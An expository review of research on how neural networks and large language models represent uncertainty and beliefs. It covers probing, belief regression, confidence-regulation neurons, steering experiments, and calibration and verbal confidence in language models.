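
Learning more about the state can't remove all the uncertainty about the symbol. Even someone who knew the next state was A would have 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the next symbol, because A emits 0 a fifth of the time.

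In this process, a linear probe can't distinguish the probability of state A from the probability that the next symbol is 1. The second is always 0.2 plus 0.6 times the first, so any activation that is linear in one is linear in the other. A network that computed only next-symbol probabilities would therefore pass a test for beliefs about the state.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which uncertainty about the current position in a cycle can change while uncertainty about the next symbol stays the same. The cycle is a 0, a 1 and a random bit, repeated, and the observer doesn't know where in it the sequence begins. Before any symbols appear, all three positions are equally probable, so the uncertainty about the position is 1.58 bits. After a 1 and then a 0, two equally probable positions remain,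 so it is 1 bit. After a 0 and then a 1, the random bit must come next, so it is zero. In all three cases the next symbol is equally likely to be a 0 or a 1.

### Keeping a width that training did not ask for

A network trained only on correct answers can encode more information about uncertainty than it needs to produce its output. Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, trained small networks on nine tasks from perception research. The inputs were spike counts from simulated neurons with Poisson noise. The gain of these neurons varied from trial to trial, which changed the quality of the evidence. The networks received only the true stimulus or category as feedback, never a probability.

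In the tasks with categories, the loss pushes the outputs towards the posterior probabilities. The tasks with continuous answers used mean squared error, which the posterior mean minimises, so a network could give the best possible answers while discarding the width of the posterior. To test whether this had happened, Orhan and Ma froze the hidden layer of a network that had learned to estimate a stimulus from two populations of input neurons. They then connected this layer to a new network that also received input from a third population.

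The new network can only combine the evidence correctly if the frozen layer contains information about the width. Suppose the first two populations point to 4 degrees, and the third points to 10 degrees with a variance of 20. The best estimate is 6 degrees if the variance from the first two is 10, and 8 degrees if it is 40. The combined networks performed close to the optimum, so the frozen layer had retained most of the information about the width. This held even when the frozen layer came from a network trained to add an eye position to the location of an object, a task in which the best answer doesn't depend on how reliable each input is.

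This test most resembles decoding with a learned decoder, because the new layers learn from the true stimulus and are never given an estimate of uncertainty. It shows that the width was available, but it was the second network that learned to use it. Orhan and Ma expect such information to be generally decodable, since even a small number of random projections preserves much of the input.

Their evidence that networks use uncertainty comes from a recurrent network that tracked a moving stimulus. At each step, the best estimate combines the previous estimate with the new evidence and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain, so good tracking requires information about how uncertain the previous estimate was. The network came much closer to the optimum than a model that weighted the two equally. In a separate test on cue combination, they trained a network on only 50 examples, in which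 both populations had the same gain, and then gave it populations with different gains. The network shifted its relative weighting of the two populations in the right direction, with errors 10.9 per cent above the optimum. A network that had only memorised its training conditions couldn't have done this, though the test varied only one source of uncertainty.

A correlational search in the same networks found that the form of the uncertainty signal depends strongly on the task. In the network that added eye position to location, stronger input, meaning better evidence, made hidden activity sparser (correlation 0.81) but hardly changed its average (0.09). Most input weights were negative and most units had a positive baseline, so stronger input silenced more units but drove the rest harder, and the two effects cancelled in the average. In a task where the network judged whether two signals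 had a common cause, average activity correlated with input strength, but sparseness barely did.

Where uncertainty appeared also depended on the readout. When Orhan and Ma replaced the linear readout in the continuous tasks with one that divides by total activity, uncertainty appeared in the average activity instead of the sparseness. A researcher looking for a single signature of uncertainty would have found it in some of these networks and missed it in others that performed just as well.

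### Precision that changes what a network learns

*Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction* (Foucault and Meyniel, 2021) provides more direct evidence that a network uses uncertainty. The networks predict the next item in a sequence of 0s and 1s. The latent state is the probability of a 1, which stays constant for a while and then jumps to a new value without warning.

Uncertainty about the next symbol depends only on the mean of the posterior, but an observer also needs the precision to know how far to revise the estimate. An observer who starts with a flat prior and assumes that the probability of a 1 is constant will estimate it at 0.5 after seeing either two 1s in four symbols or ten in twenty. If the next symbol is a 1, the estimate should rise to 0.57 in the first case but only to 0.52 in the second. The learning rate, which is the change in the estimate divided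 by the prediction error, is 0.14 and 0.04 respectively. When the probability can jump, a run of surprising symbols should lower the precision and raise the learning rate again.

Each network had 11 gated recurrent units, which carry activity from one step to the next and can multiply each other's signals. The networks were trained only to predict accurately, and twenty of them reached 99 per cent of optimal performance on average. In a correlational part of the study, Foucault and Meyniel then fitted a linear probe to the logarithm of the ideal observer's precision. On new sequences, the median correlation between the probe's output and the correct value was 0.82.

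A probe for precision could succeed by decoding the prediction instead, since precision tends to be higher when the estimated probability is near 0 or 1. Foucault and Meyniel therefore measured how much information the decoded precision shared with the network's prediction. The median was 0.7, close to the ideal observer's 0.6. In networks without the multiplying mechanism, it was 5.2, so most of what looked like precision in those networks overlapped with the prediction.

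The probes give one direction in the activations for the prediction and another for the precision. The researchers then added a vector to the activations at right angles to the prediction direction, chosen to change the decoded precision by a set amount. This did not change the current prediction, so the error when the next symbol arrived was also the same. After that symbol, the learning rate had changed as Bayes' rule requires, with lower precision leading to a larger revision. The same procedure had no significant effect in three kinds of network that lacked one part of the architecture.

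For uncertainty, Harding's criterion of use requires an intervention like this one, which changes the width but not the centre. The altered activations may still lie outside the network's natural range, but a general disruption is less plausible because the comparison networks showed no effect. The result concerns only a scalar summary of the posterior.

These networks represent some information that is irrelevant to the next prediction. In another version of the task, the probability of a 1 depended on the previous symbol, so there were two latent probabilities, and only one was relevant to each prediction. Linear probes recovered the precision of both, with median correlations of 0.77 and 0.76.

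### Regressing activations on a belief

Other researchers train the probe on the entire belief. If a is the vector of activations and b the vector of correct probabilities for the hidden states, they fit

b ≈ Wa + c

and test the weights W and constants c on new inputs. This belief regression is a hybrid of the two approaches. It assumes a code for the latent state, as the decoding approach does, because it works best if activity is a linear function of the posterior, as in a distributed distributional code. But its target is an ideal observer's posterior, calculated from the input, as in many correlational studies.

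A regression can fit well even if it assumes the wrong code. Suppose a unit's activation is the log odds of state A, as in a linear population code. If the correct probabilities are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, a straight line fitted to predict the probability from this activation has an R² of 0.99. Researchers would need many inputs for which the correct probability is close to 0 or 1 to see that the relationship is curved.

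Belief regression can also hide a network's mistakes. A network in the two-state example might move its belief only half as far from 0.5 as it should. After a single 1, it would give state A a probability of 0.62 instead of 0.74, and predict another 1 with probability 0.57 instead of 0.64. The regression would still recover 0.74 exactly and fit perfectly, because larger weights would compensate for the error. To notice the error, the researcher has to compare the network's outputs with the correct ones.

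The fit can also be high before training, because a network with random weights still preserves much of the input in its activations. For two-symbol sequences from the example, the last symbol alone accounts for 78 per cent of the variation in the correct belief.

### Beliefs in networks that predict reward

Untrained networks are central to the study by Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*. They trained recurrent networks to predict future reward in tasks that other researchers had given to mice. An odour signals a reward 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later, but in one version a tenth of the rewards never come. The longer the wait, the more an ideal observer should suspect that no reward is coming. If none has come by the time half of the delivered rewards have arrived, the probability that one is still on its way has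 fallen from 0.9 to 0.45/0.55 = 0.82.

The correct belief assigns a probability to each of 25 states, which combine the phase of the trial with the time elapsed. The network is trained to predict a single number, the expected future reward, which is a weighted sum of these probabilities. After training, networks with 50 units had nearly the same prediction errors as a model that computes the full belief.

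Belief regression on new trials gave an average R² of 0.67 in the version with missing rewards and 0.61 in the version without. Before training, the same networks gave 0.41 and 0.38. More than half of the fit was therefore present before training, so only the increase needs explaining. Because the networks were deterministic, Hennig and colleagues added a little noise to the activations to keep the regression from relying on minute differences.

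They also made random networks with larger initial weights, so that each input affected the activity for longer, and trained only the output weights. With suitable settings, these networks predicted reward nearly as well as the fully trained ones, and linear probes could decode beliefs from them. A readout could combine the time courses of this random activity into almost any signal, including the belief.

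The trained networks differed from the random ones in how their activity changed over time. In the version with missing rewards, the belief should return to its resting state about 15 steps after an odour if nothing happens, and sooner after a reward. Every trained network took longer to settle after an odour than after a reward, while the best random networks took about 200 steps after either. Matching this pattern is less demanding than matching the belief at every moment, but random networks failed this test even though they passed the regression.

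Hennig and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations, but one of their results is evidence that a network doesn't need the full belief to predict reward. Networks with only two units learned to predict reward accurately, yet their activity fitted the beliefs much less well than that of larger networks. A belief that a probe can recover from a larger network may therefore be more than the network needs for its output, though it could still be useful for other tasks in the same environment.

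### Belief states in transformers

Shai and colleagues applied belief regression to transformers, the architecture of current language models. A transformer maintains a vector of activations, called the residual stream, for each position in the sequence, and every layer adds to it. They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol emitted by hidden Markov models with three to five states.

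With three states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. For a process called Mess3, the correct beliefs form a fractal in this triangle. A linear map from the 64 activations of the last layer reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when the researchers fitted the map to 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted map sent every input to the centre of the triangle, so the regression can't produce the fractal from unrelated activations.

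In Mess3, as in the two-state example, the next-symbol probabilities preserve the differences between beliefs, so the fractal might reflect only what the network was trained to output. To separate beliefs from next-symbol predictions, Shai and colleagues used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows where the triplet starts and has seen its first bit gives the second bit even odds, whether the first was 0 or 1. A network that kept only its next-symbol prediction would therefore lose the first bit, which it needs to predict the third.

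This process has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. The researchers compared the distances between pairs of beliefs with the distances between their representations in the transformer, and found an R² of 0.95. When they used distances between next-symbol predictions instead, R² was 0.31. The regression was fitted to beliefs, which favours them in this comparison, but it couldn't have separated beliefs with identical activations.

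Shai and colleagues found this structure only when they joined the activations of all layers. The last layer can lose distinctions that don't affect the next symbol, so a researcher who probed it alone would have concluded that the network had no beliefs beyond its predictions. Failing to find the structure across all layers would not have been conclusive either. The same paper mentions a transformer that someone built by hand to solve this task perfectly, in which the beliefs are not linearly represented.

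The experiment separates beliefs from predictions, but it doesn't test whether the network represents uncertainty as a single number. Shai and colleagues also say they didn't test whether the network uses the represented beliefs to do Bayesian updating.

### Approximate beliefs

An exact update is sequential, because each new belief depends on the one before. A transformer's attention, the mechanism that brings information from earlier positions to the current one, works on all positions in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) argue that transformers therefore carry out a constrained, parallel version of partial Bayesian inference. They adapted the equations for optimal prediction to the limits of attention, and used the adapted equations to predict the attention patterns and the geometry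 of the activations in detail.

The two-state example shows how a parallel shortcut can differ from the correct belief. Suppose each symbol contributes separately to the probability of A, which starts at 0.5. A 1 in the latest position adds 0.24, and a 1 in the position before it adds 0.19, because the state has had more time to switch. After two 1s the total is 0.93, although the correct belief is 0.84. Later processing could correct the difference, but a researcher who regressed the intermediate activations on the correct belief would be using the wrong target. The regression might still fit well, since the total and the correct belief rise and fall together. Checking for the specific errors that a constrained update would produce is a stricter test of how the network computes its belief.

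In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) call tasks with known posteriors "Bayesian wind tunnels". In their transformers, which had two to three million parameters, attention patterns settled early in training. The value vectors, which hold the content that attention passes on, encoded the posterior with increasing resolution as training continued. Agarwal and colleagues regard such results as a lower bound, because the results show that transformers can perform Bayesian updates on well-specified problems, but not that large models do so on ordinary text.

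### Separate beliefs about separate causes

When several hidden causes produce the data, the number of values needed to specify a joint belief grows quickly with the number of causes. Two independent causes with three states each have nine joint states, so the joint belief has eight free numbers, but two separate beliefs need only four in total. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers use this smaller representation, with separate beliefs about independent processes. The uncertainties about independent causes add, so an observer with 0.83 bits of uncertainty about one cause and 0.65 about the other has 1.48 bits of joint uncertainty.

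*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this to causes that influence each other. Two simulated agents take turns, each responding to the other's last action, and a four-layer transformer learns to predict both. The researchers proved that an observer who sees all the actions, and starts with independent beliefs about the agents, can keep tracking them separately. In the main experiment, this reduces the belief from 11 dimensions to 5. After training, linear probes recovered the belief about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992.

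As in the reward networks, some of that fit was present before training. With the agents' roles swapped, R² was already at least 0.83 in the untrained transformer. Training cut the share of variation that the probes left unexplained by a factor of 40 to 280 across the two arrangements. A control with shuffled beliefs gave an R² of about zero throughout, so it would not have revealed how well the probes fit the untrained network.

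Ehrlich and colleagues also tested whether the transformer uses these beliefs. They replaced the belief about one agent in the activations with one from a different sequence, leaving the belief about the other agent in place. Then they compared the network's next prediction with the one Bayes' rule gives for this combination of beliefs. The intervention closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the network's original prediction and the Bayesian one. Blending the inserted belief with the original one gave intermediate predictions. Steering was not this effective for every process they tried, so researchers can't always replace a belief that a probe can read.

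This is good evidence that the network predicts from the represented probabilities. It is less specific to uncertainty than the experiment on precision, because replacing a belief usually changes both the most probable state and the spread of the probabilities. With only two hidden states, these two can't be separated, since the probability of A determines both which state is more likely and how uncertain the observer is.

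Whether the beliefs stay separate depends on what the observer sees. In another experiment, Ehrlich and colleagues removed one agent's actions from the data. The agents behaved as before, but the correct beliefs about them became entangled and grew from 8 dimensions to about 22. The transformers' activations also spread over more dimensions, 27 on average instead of 16 by the researchers' measure. A probe designed to find separate beliefs would have the wrong target in these networks, even though it was based on a correct description of how each agent behaves.

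In all these experiments, the researcher knows which geometry to look for. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for searching without that knowledge and tests it first on a toy model with a known answer. The main difficulty is that a triangle of activations need not represent a belief over three states. Three groups of units might also span a triangle because one responds near the start of a text, another in the middle and the third near the end. When the researchers applied the method to large pretrained language models, only one candidate had support from both prediction and intervention.

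## Large language models

Researchers usually can't calculate the correct belief for a large language model that answers ordinary questions, because nobody knows the process that generated its training text. They rely on proxies instead, and different proxies measure different kinds of uncertainty.

### Five kinds of uncertainty

Language models write text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose that people ask a model for the capital of Australia many times. It starts 40 per cent of its replies with "Canberra", 30 per cent with "It" (as in "It's Canberra") and 30 per cent with "Sydney". On one occasion it answers "Canberra" and rates its confidence at 90 per cent. In a survey, 50 people out of 100 say Sydney, 40 say Canberra and 10 say Melbourne. A researcher could train a probe on any of five targets:

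| Uncertainty | Target for the probe | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Over the next token | Entropy of the first token | 1.57 bits |
| Over the meaning of the answer | Entropy after grouping replies with the same meaning | 0.88 bits |
| About being correct | Whether the model's answer is right | Right |
| As stated in words | The model's rating of its confidence | 90 per cent |
| Among people | Entropy of the survey answers | 1.36 bits |

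The entropy over meanings is lower than the entropy over tokens because two of the three openings lead to the same answer. In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) also distinguish semantic uncertainty, which comes from the many possible meanings and continuations of a prompt, from factual uncertainty about whether the generated content is true. A model that gave the same wrong answer every time would have no entropy over meanings.

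Probes are most often trained to predict correctness, which is an outcome rather than a degree of uncertainty. A correct answer gets the same label whether the model produced it reliably or by chance. Over many questions, a probe trained on these labels learns to estimate how often the model is right when its activations look a certain way. This helps people decide whether to trust an answer but, as with the thermometer, it doesn't show that the model has an estimate of its own reliability.

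### The output layer as a known code

Of the five kinds, only uncertainty over the next token comes with a code that researchers know in advance. The model has a fixed set of weights for every token in its vocabulary. It multiplies its final activations, h, by these weights and adds up the products to give each token a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, so that

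log p(token | input) = Σ wᵢ(token) hᵢ + constant

The constant is the same for every token. This is the equation for a linear probabilistic population code, with the next token as the latent state. Researchers studying neurons would have to assume the weights or fit them to recordings. In a language model, the weights are part of the network, and the model uses the resulting probabilities to select the next token. A probe, by contrast, may decode uncertainty that the model doesn't use.

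Suppose there are three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the entropy is 1.20 bits. Halving the scores to 1, 0.5 and 0 changes the probabilities to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 and raises the entropy to 1.47 bits. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, so a program that always picks the most probable token would make the same choice both times. Changing the scale of the scores can therefore change a model's confidence without changing its prediction.

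### Neurons that regulate confidence

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that some neurons regulate the model's confidence. They act through the final layer normalisation, which divides the activations by their standard deviation just before the output layer. If a neuron adds a large component that has no direct effect on the output scores, the normalisation shrinks the rest of the activations, including the part that determines the scores.

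For example, suppose the part of the activation vector that affects the scores has length 10, and a neuron adds a component of length 17.3 at right angles to it. The total length is now √(10² + 17.3²) ≈ 20. If the normalisation divides by the total length, it now divides by 20 instead of 10, which halves every score, as in the example with three tokens.

In GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 768 activations per position, about a dozen directions have almost no effect on the scores. Stolfo and colleagues found that entropy neurons, a group earlier researchers had identified, write almost exclusively to these directions. To test the mechanism, they fixed single neurons at their average activation and measured the change in the model's loss. They then repeated the test with the normalisation held fixed, which made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons but substantially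 reduced the effect of six entropy neurons. They also found entropy neurons in several other model families, including in LLaMA2 with 7 billion parameters.

One experiment used passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once. GPT-2 Small predicts the second copy with much lower entropy, because it can look up what came next in the first. During the second copy, one entropy neuron became more active. When the researchers kept its activation from rising above its average for the first copy, the entropy fell by up to a further 70 per cent. The neuron seems to work as a hedge, because on ordinary text it made correct predictions slightly worse but prevented very large losses when the model was confident and wrong.

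This is strong evidence by the criterion of functionality, because changing the neuron changes the model's confidence through a known mechanism. But the neuron's activation is a poor measure of uncertainty. In the repeated passages it rises while entropy falls, so a researcher who searched this text for correlations would conclude that the neuron signals confidence, although its effect is to reduce confidence. The activation is also not specific to uncertainty, since it responds to repetition. The model's total uncertainty depends on both the neuron and the scores it rescales.

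The same paper describes a second group, token frequency neurons, which move the model's predictions towards or away from each token's frequency in the training text. When the 410-million-parameter Pythia model was less certain, its predictions tended to be closer to these frequencies, much as an observer with poor evidence relies on a prior.

### Why the code does not extend to facts

The output layer gives a posterior over the next token. This differs from a posterior over the answer to a question, partly because equivalent wordings, such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", split the probability of one answer. Multiple-choice questions reduce this problem because the next token can be the letter of an answer. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, summed the probabilities of variants such as "A",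 "A." and "a" before calculating the entropy over the options.

A language model's token probabilities describe what the text is likely to contain. If 60 per cent of the training texts that answer a certain question repeat a myth, the best prediction gives the myth a probability of 60 per cent, even if the rest of the training text contains enough evidence to show that it is false. Some uncertainty about tokens also has nothing to do with missing knowledge. After "The coin landed on", a good model should give "heads" and "tails" about equal probability, even if its training text covered coins thoroughly.

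Further training can also change how well the probabilities match accuracy. Moore and colleagues compared 15 pairs of models, each a base model and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. On multiple-choice questions, fine-tuning worsened calibration by many of their measures.

Grammaticality, like uncertainty about facts, affects the probability of a text but is not the same thing. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained linear probes to distinguish ordinary sentences from copies with inserted, deleted or shuffled words. The probes were better than sentence probability at identifying grammatical sentences, but worse at identifying sentences with plausible meanings. Their scores correlated only weakly with sentence probability. With one model, probes trained on English distinguished acceptable from unacceptable Swedish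 sentences with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.66 for sentence probability. Activations can therefore contain information that the output probabilities mix with other things. This may also be true of uncertainty about facts, but researchers have to search for it because nobody knows how activations would encode it.

### Probes for correctness

Most of these searches are correlational and use probes that predict whether the model's answers are right. Published methods differ in their inputs, probes, prompts and labels at once, which makes it hard to tell what accounts for a good result. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied these choices separately. They compared 19 kinds of probe input on seven datasets of yes-or-no, multiple-choice and short factual questions.

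When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, complex inputs rarely outperformed simple ones. Linear probes did well on raw activations and on measures of the model's attention. More powerful probes improved results for weak inputs but added little for strong ones, and they generally did worse on new datasets. About 128 to 256 labelled answers were enough for useful performance.

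Changing the dataset reduced accuracy, especially when the type of question also changed, so the methods were only partly invariant to the dataset. Raw activations lost much of their advantage, while compact summaries, such as the ten highest token probabilities or a measure of dispersion called internal variance, kept more of their performance. A probe with thousands of inputs can learn features of wrong answers that are specific to one dataset, but ten sorted probabilities contain little information about topic or format.

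A probe's accuracy also depends on how its training answers are labelled. Srey and colleagues tried three automatic ways of deciding whether an answer was right, including one that measures how many words it shares with the reference answer. Under such a rule, "the capital is Canberra" can score badly against "Canberra" although it is correct. Probes did best when trained on labels from another language model, which could take meaning into account. Asking for a one-sentence explanation generally made probes less accurate than asking for the answer alone, even though the model's own accuracy did not fall. The probes may therefore not be detecting a general uncertainty signal.

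These results concern sensitivity and invariance, not whether the model uses what the probes find.

### Bayesian models of the activations

Dakhmouche and colleagues came closer to the decoding approach by modelling the activations themselves. They used Bayesian linear regression to predict the change in each activation from one layer to the next. They fitted one set of regressions to questions the language model had answered correctly and another to questions it had answered incorrectly. For a new question, they calculated how probable the observed activations were under each set.

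This amounts to a model of p(r | s), where s is whether the answer is correct. If the activations are three times as probable under the "correct" regressions as under the "incorrect" ones, and the language model is right 70 per cent of the time, Bayes' rule gives odds of 3 × 0.7/0.3 = 7 to 1, or a probability of 0.88. Treating thousands of activations as independent would produce extreme overconfidence, as it does with voxels that share noise. The researchers instead trained another regression to predict correctness from the probabilities, which makes the last step correlational.

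They trained the method on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions and tested it on about 14,000 others. These are the AUROCs for three ways of predicting correctness, using the best Bayesian version for each model:

| Predictor | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-8B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest output probability | 0.8089 | 0.6498 | 0.7905 | 0.7430 |
| Regression on raw activations | 0.8112 | 0.8289 | 0.7947 | 0.7694 |
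| Best Bayesian version | 0.8119 | 0.8291 | 0.7956 | 0.7700 |

The Bayesian versions beat the output probability by a wide margin only for Qwen3-8B, and a regression on raw activations did almost as well in every case. The largest gain over raw activations was 0.0009, smaller than the variation between repeated fits. The comparison also slightly favours the Bayesian method because it uses the best of six versions. The study is good evidence that, in at least one model, activations can predict errors that the output probability misses, but weak evidence that the Bayesian treatment helps.

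The posteriors also belong to the researchers' regressions, not to the language model.

In a separate test, each of the four language models answered open-ended trivia questions and then judged its own answers while a probe read its activations. The probe's AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.90, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between sampled answers. The probe had an advantage because the researchers trained it on correctness labels, which semantic entropy does not need.

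### When the training questions are too easy

A probe can't learn to detect uncertainty if the model is hardly ever wrong. This problem grows as models improve, because the questions with known answers become easy for them. If a model gets 95 per cent of the training questions right, a probe that always outputs 95 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated on average, though it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On harder questions, of which the model gets 40 per cent right, the same probe is 55 percentage points too confident.

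Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, tried to avoid this problem by slightly damaging the model, using either dropout or unlearning. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the model's attention layers. Unlearning adjusts the weights to make the model worse at a chosen set of questions. They trained a probe on the damaged model's activations as it answered 1,000 easy questions, then applied the probe to the original model.

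The test questions included the hardest part of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On hard questions, probes trained on the damaged model were notably better calibrated than probes trained on the undamaged model, and they did almost as well on easy ones. This suggests that a damaged model answering an easy question has something in common with an undamaged model answering a hard one. The result also supports an unusual kind of invariance, because the cause of the errors changed between training and testing.

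It still doesn't show that the original model uses the signal. Damaging the model alters many things besides uncertainty, and Hager and colleagues did so to create training data for a probe, not to test whether a particular representation changes the model's behaviour.

### A probe against a cheaper baseline

Reading activations is worthwhile only if it provides information about uncertainty that the output does not. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) compared the two using physics problems with irrelevant details. In one problem, the model has to calculate an object's kinetic energy, but the text also mentions the laboratory's floor area. When the floor area was changed from 10 to 80 square metres, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still gave the right answer, but the probability it assigned to that answer fell to about 36 per cent of its original value.

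The researchers wrote 155 families of four problems, with one irrelevant detail varying within each family. They used a computer algebra system to check that the detail couldn't affect the answer. They called a family sensitive if changing the detail reduced the log probability of the right answer by at least 0.5, a fall in probability of about 39 per cent. Qwen was sensitive on 70 of 140 families and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 32, but both models were sensitive on only 25.

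A linear probe on Qwen's activations, read before the model began to answer, predicted which families were sensitive with an AUROC of 0.760. A classifier that used only the words of the problem reached 0.651, and one trained on the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities reached 0.727. Mishra and colleagues compared the probe with the entropy classifier by resampling the families 10,000 times and scoring both on each sample. The difference was 0.033, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.074 to 0.141. The interval includes zero, so the data don't show that the probe was better. The reported probe also came from the best of 28 layers, and the interval doesn't account for that choice.

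Specificity is also a problem, because a probe trained to predict whether the model would answer correctly predicted sensitivity just as well, with an AUROC of 0.766. After the researchers removed the part of the sensitivity probe's score that correctness could explain, its AUROC was still 0.738, so it wasn't only detecting hard problems. On physics domains not included in its training data, it scored 0.750, but this was statistically indistinguishable from results with shuffled labels.

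They also switched off four attention heads (separate parts of the attention mechanism) in a single layer of Qwen. On 20 strongly sensitive families, this more than reversed the fall in probability, whereas random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Accuracy on other problems stayed about the same. Adding the probe's direction to the activations was less effective, making only 37 per cent of the stable families sensitive at twice the probe's normal scale. The heads clearly affect how irrelevant details change the model's confidence, but this effect is a fault in its confidence and not a representation of uncertainty.

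### Predicting how uncertain people are

Activations can also carry information about someone else's uncertainty. Moore and colleagues gave language models 421 general-knowledge questions that older adults had answered in an earlier study. For each layer, they fitted a linear regression to predict the entropy of the adults' answers from the model's activations, and tested it on questions left out of the fit.

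In a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, the predictions correlated with human entropy at about 0.6, compared with 0.32 for the best measure based on the model's output. Part of this gap exists because the researchers fitted the regression to human answers but did not fit the output measures. Even so, the activations evidently contain information about which questions divide people.

This doesn't mean that the model is uncertain about those questions. It could be sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia while its activations carry the information that many people would say Sydney. The entropy needn't reflect any individual's uncertainty either. If half the people are sure of one answer and half are sure of another, the entropy is 1 bit.

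To test whether a probe detects the model's uncertainty or information about what people find difficult, a researcher could choose questions that divide people equally and check whether the probe still predicts the model's errors. Another test could use questions that are easy for people but hard for the model, such as counting the letters in an unusual word. If the probe's output follows human difficulty in both cases, it detects information about people.

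Moore and colleagues also predicted how long people took to respond, which they interpret as a measure of individual uncertainty. Correlations with response time were generally lower than those with entropy and changed little from layer to layer, while the correlation with entropy tended to grow with depth. The results of probing for human uncertainty therefore depend on which human measure the researcher chooses.

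### How a model produces a confidence rating

When a user asks a model how confident it is, the model might work out a rating then, or it might retrieve an assessment it has already made of its answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break and a request to choose a confidence category. The model gave its rating immediately after a colon.

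The line break matters because these transformers can use only earlier tokens. At that position, the model has processed the question and the answer but hasn't reached the place where the rating will go. The researchers calculated the directions that separated high-confidence from low-confidence trials and added them to the activations. Adding them at the line break raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect was strongest in layers 30 to 35. Adding them at the token just after the line break had no effect, so the change in rating doesn't come from simply disturbing the activations at any position.

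Another experiment replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other trials, and the rating fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original activations in one layer at the line break recovered part of the confidence. Restoring them in a late layer at the final colon recovered nearly all of it, but this result is less informative because the output layer computes its scores directly from that position.

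The most specific evidence came from swapping activations between trials. When the researchers inserted the line-break activations from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one, leaving the question and answer unchanged, the confidence rating fell. The opposite swap raised it, and both effects were larger than those of swaps between trials with the same level of confidence. If the activations had carried only the content of the other trial's answer, that trial's level of confidence should not have mattered.

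Together, these experiments show that the model stores information about confidence by the end of its answer and later uses it to produce the rating. This is strong evidence of functionality for this one behaviour. Kumaran and colleagues also tested other models and datasets, including mathematics questions, and the results support some degree of invariance. They report that their interventions kept activations within the natural distribution, although such checks don't rule out every artificial pathway.

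It is less clear what the stored quantity represents. They found that it explains substantial variation in the ratings beyond the log probabilities of the answer's tokens, and suggest that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. This rules out the simplest account, that the rating only reflects how probable the wording was. Other quantities could still explain the rest, such as the total probability of all equivalent wordings or how familiar the topic is. The ratings also do not track the truth very closely, distinguishing right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71. Before calling the stored quantity the model's uncertainty, one would also want to know whether changing it affects other behaviour, such as declining to answer or looking for more information.

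### Decoding and steering a whole distribution

All the probes described so far produce a single number. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) looked for whole distributions by giving Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random whole numbers. In one example, the numbers came from a bell curve with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. The model has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so its output layer directly gives a probability distribution over the next number. After about 100 numbers, this distribution was close to the true bell curve.

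The researchers then examined the activations for lists with different means and standard deviations. The activations moved along a smooth curve when either the mean or the standard deviation changed. Probes that classified the mean were 87 per cent accurate at the first layer and 99 per cent at the last. But a probe trained to distinguish neighbouring means did worse on means further away, so no single direction represents the mean over the whole range.

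This curvature affects steering. To change the model's prediction from a mean of 300 to one of 500, the researchers moved the activations in a straight line towards those for 700. When the predicted mean reached 500, the distribution had become much too wide. Following the curve kept the standard deviation closer to 100. Steering along one direction to change only the model's estimate may therefore also change its uncertainty, and steering to change only its uncertainty could also change its estimate. The effects of the mean and the standard deviation on the activations weren't additive, so a direction that widens the prediction around 500 might not do the same around 300.

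The width of this prediction also differs from uncertainty about the mean. After 100 numbers with a standard deviation of 100, the mean is uncertain by only 100/√100 = 10. The next number is uncertain by √(100² + 10²) = 100.5, nearly all of it due to the randomness of the list. Sarfati and colleagues show that the activations carry estimates of the mean and the spread, but not that they also carry the uncertainty of those estimates. Comparing lists of 100 and 400 numbers would help test for this uncertainty, because uncertainty about the mean falls from 10 to 5 while uncertainty about the next number hardly changes.

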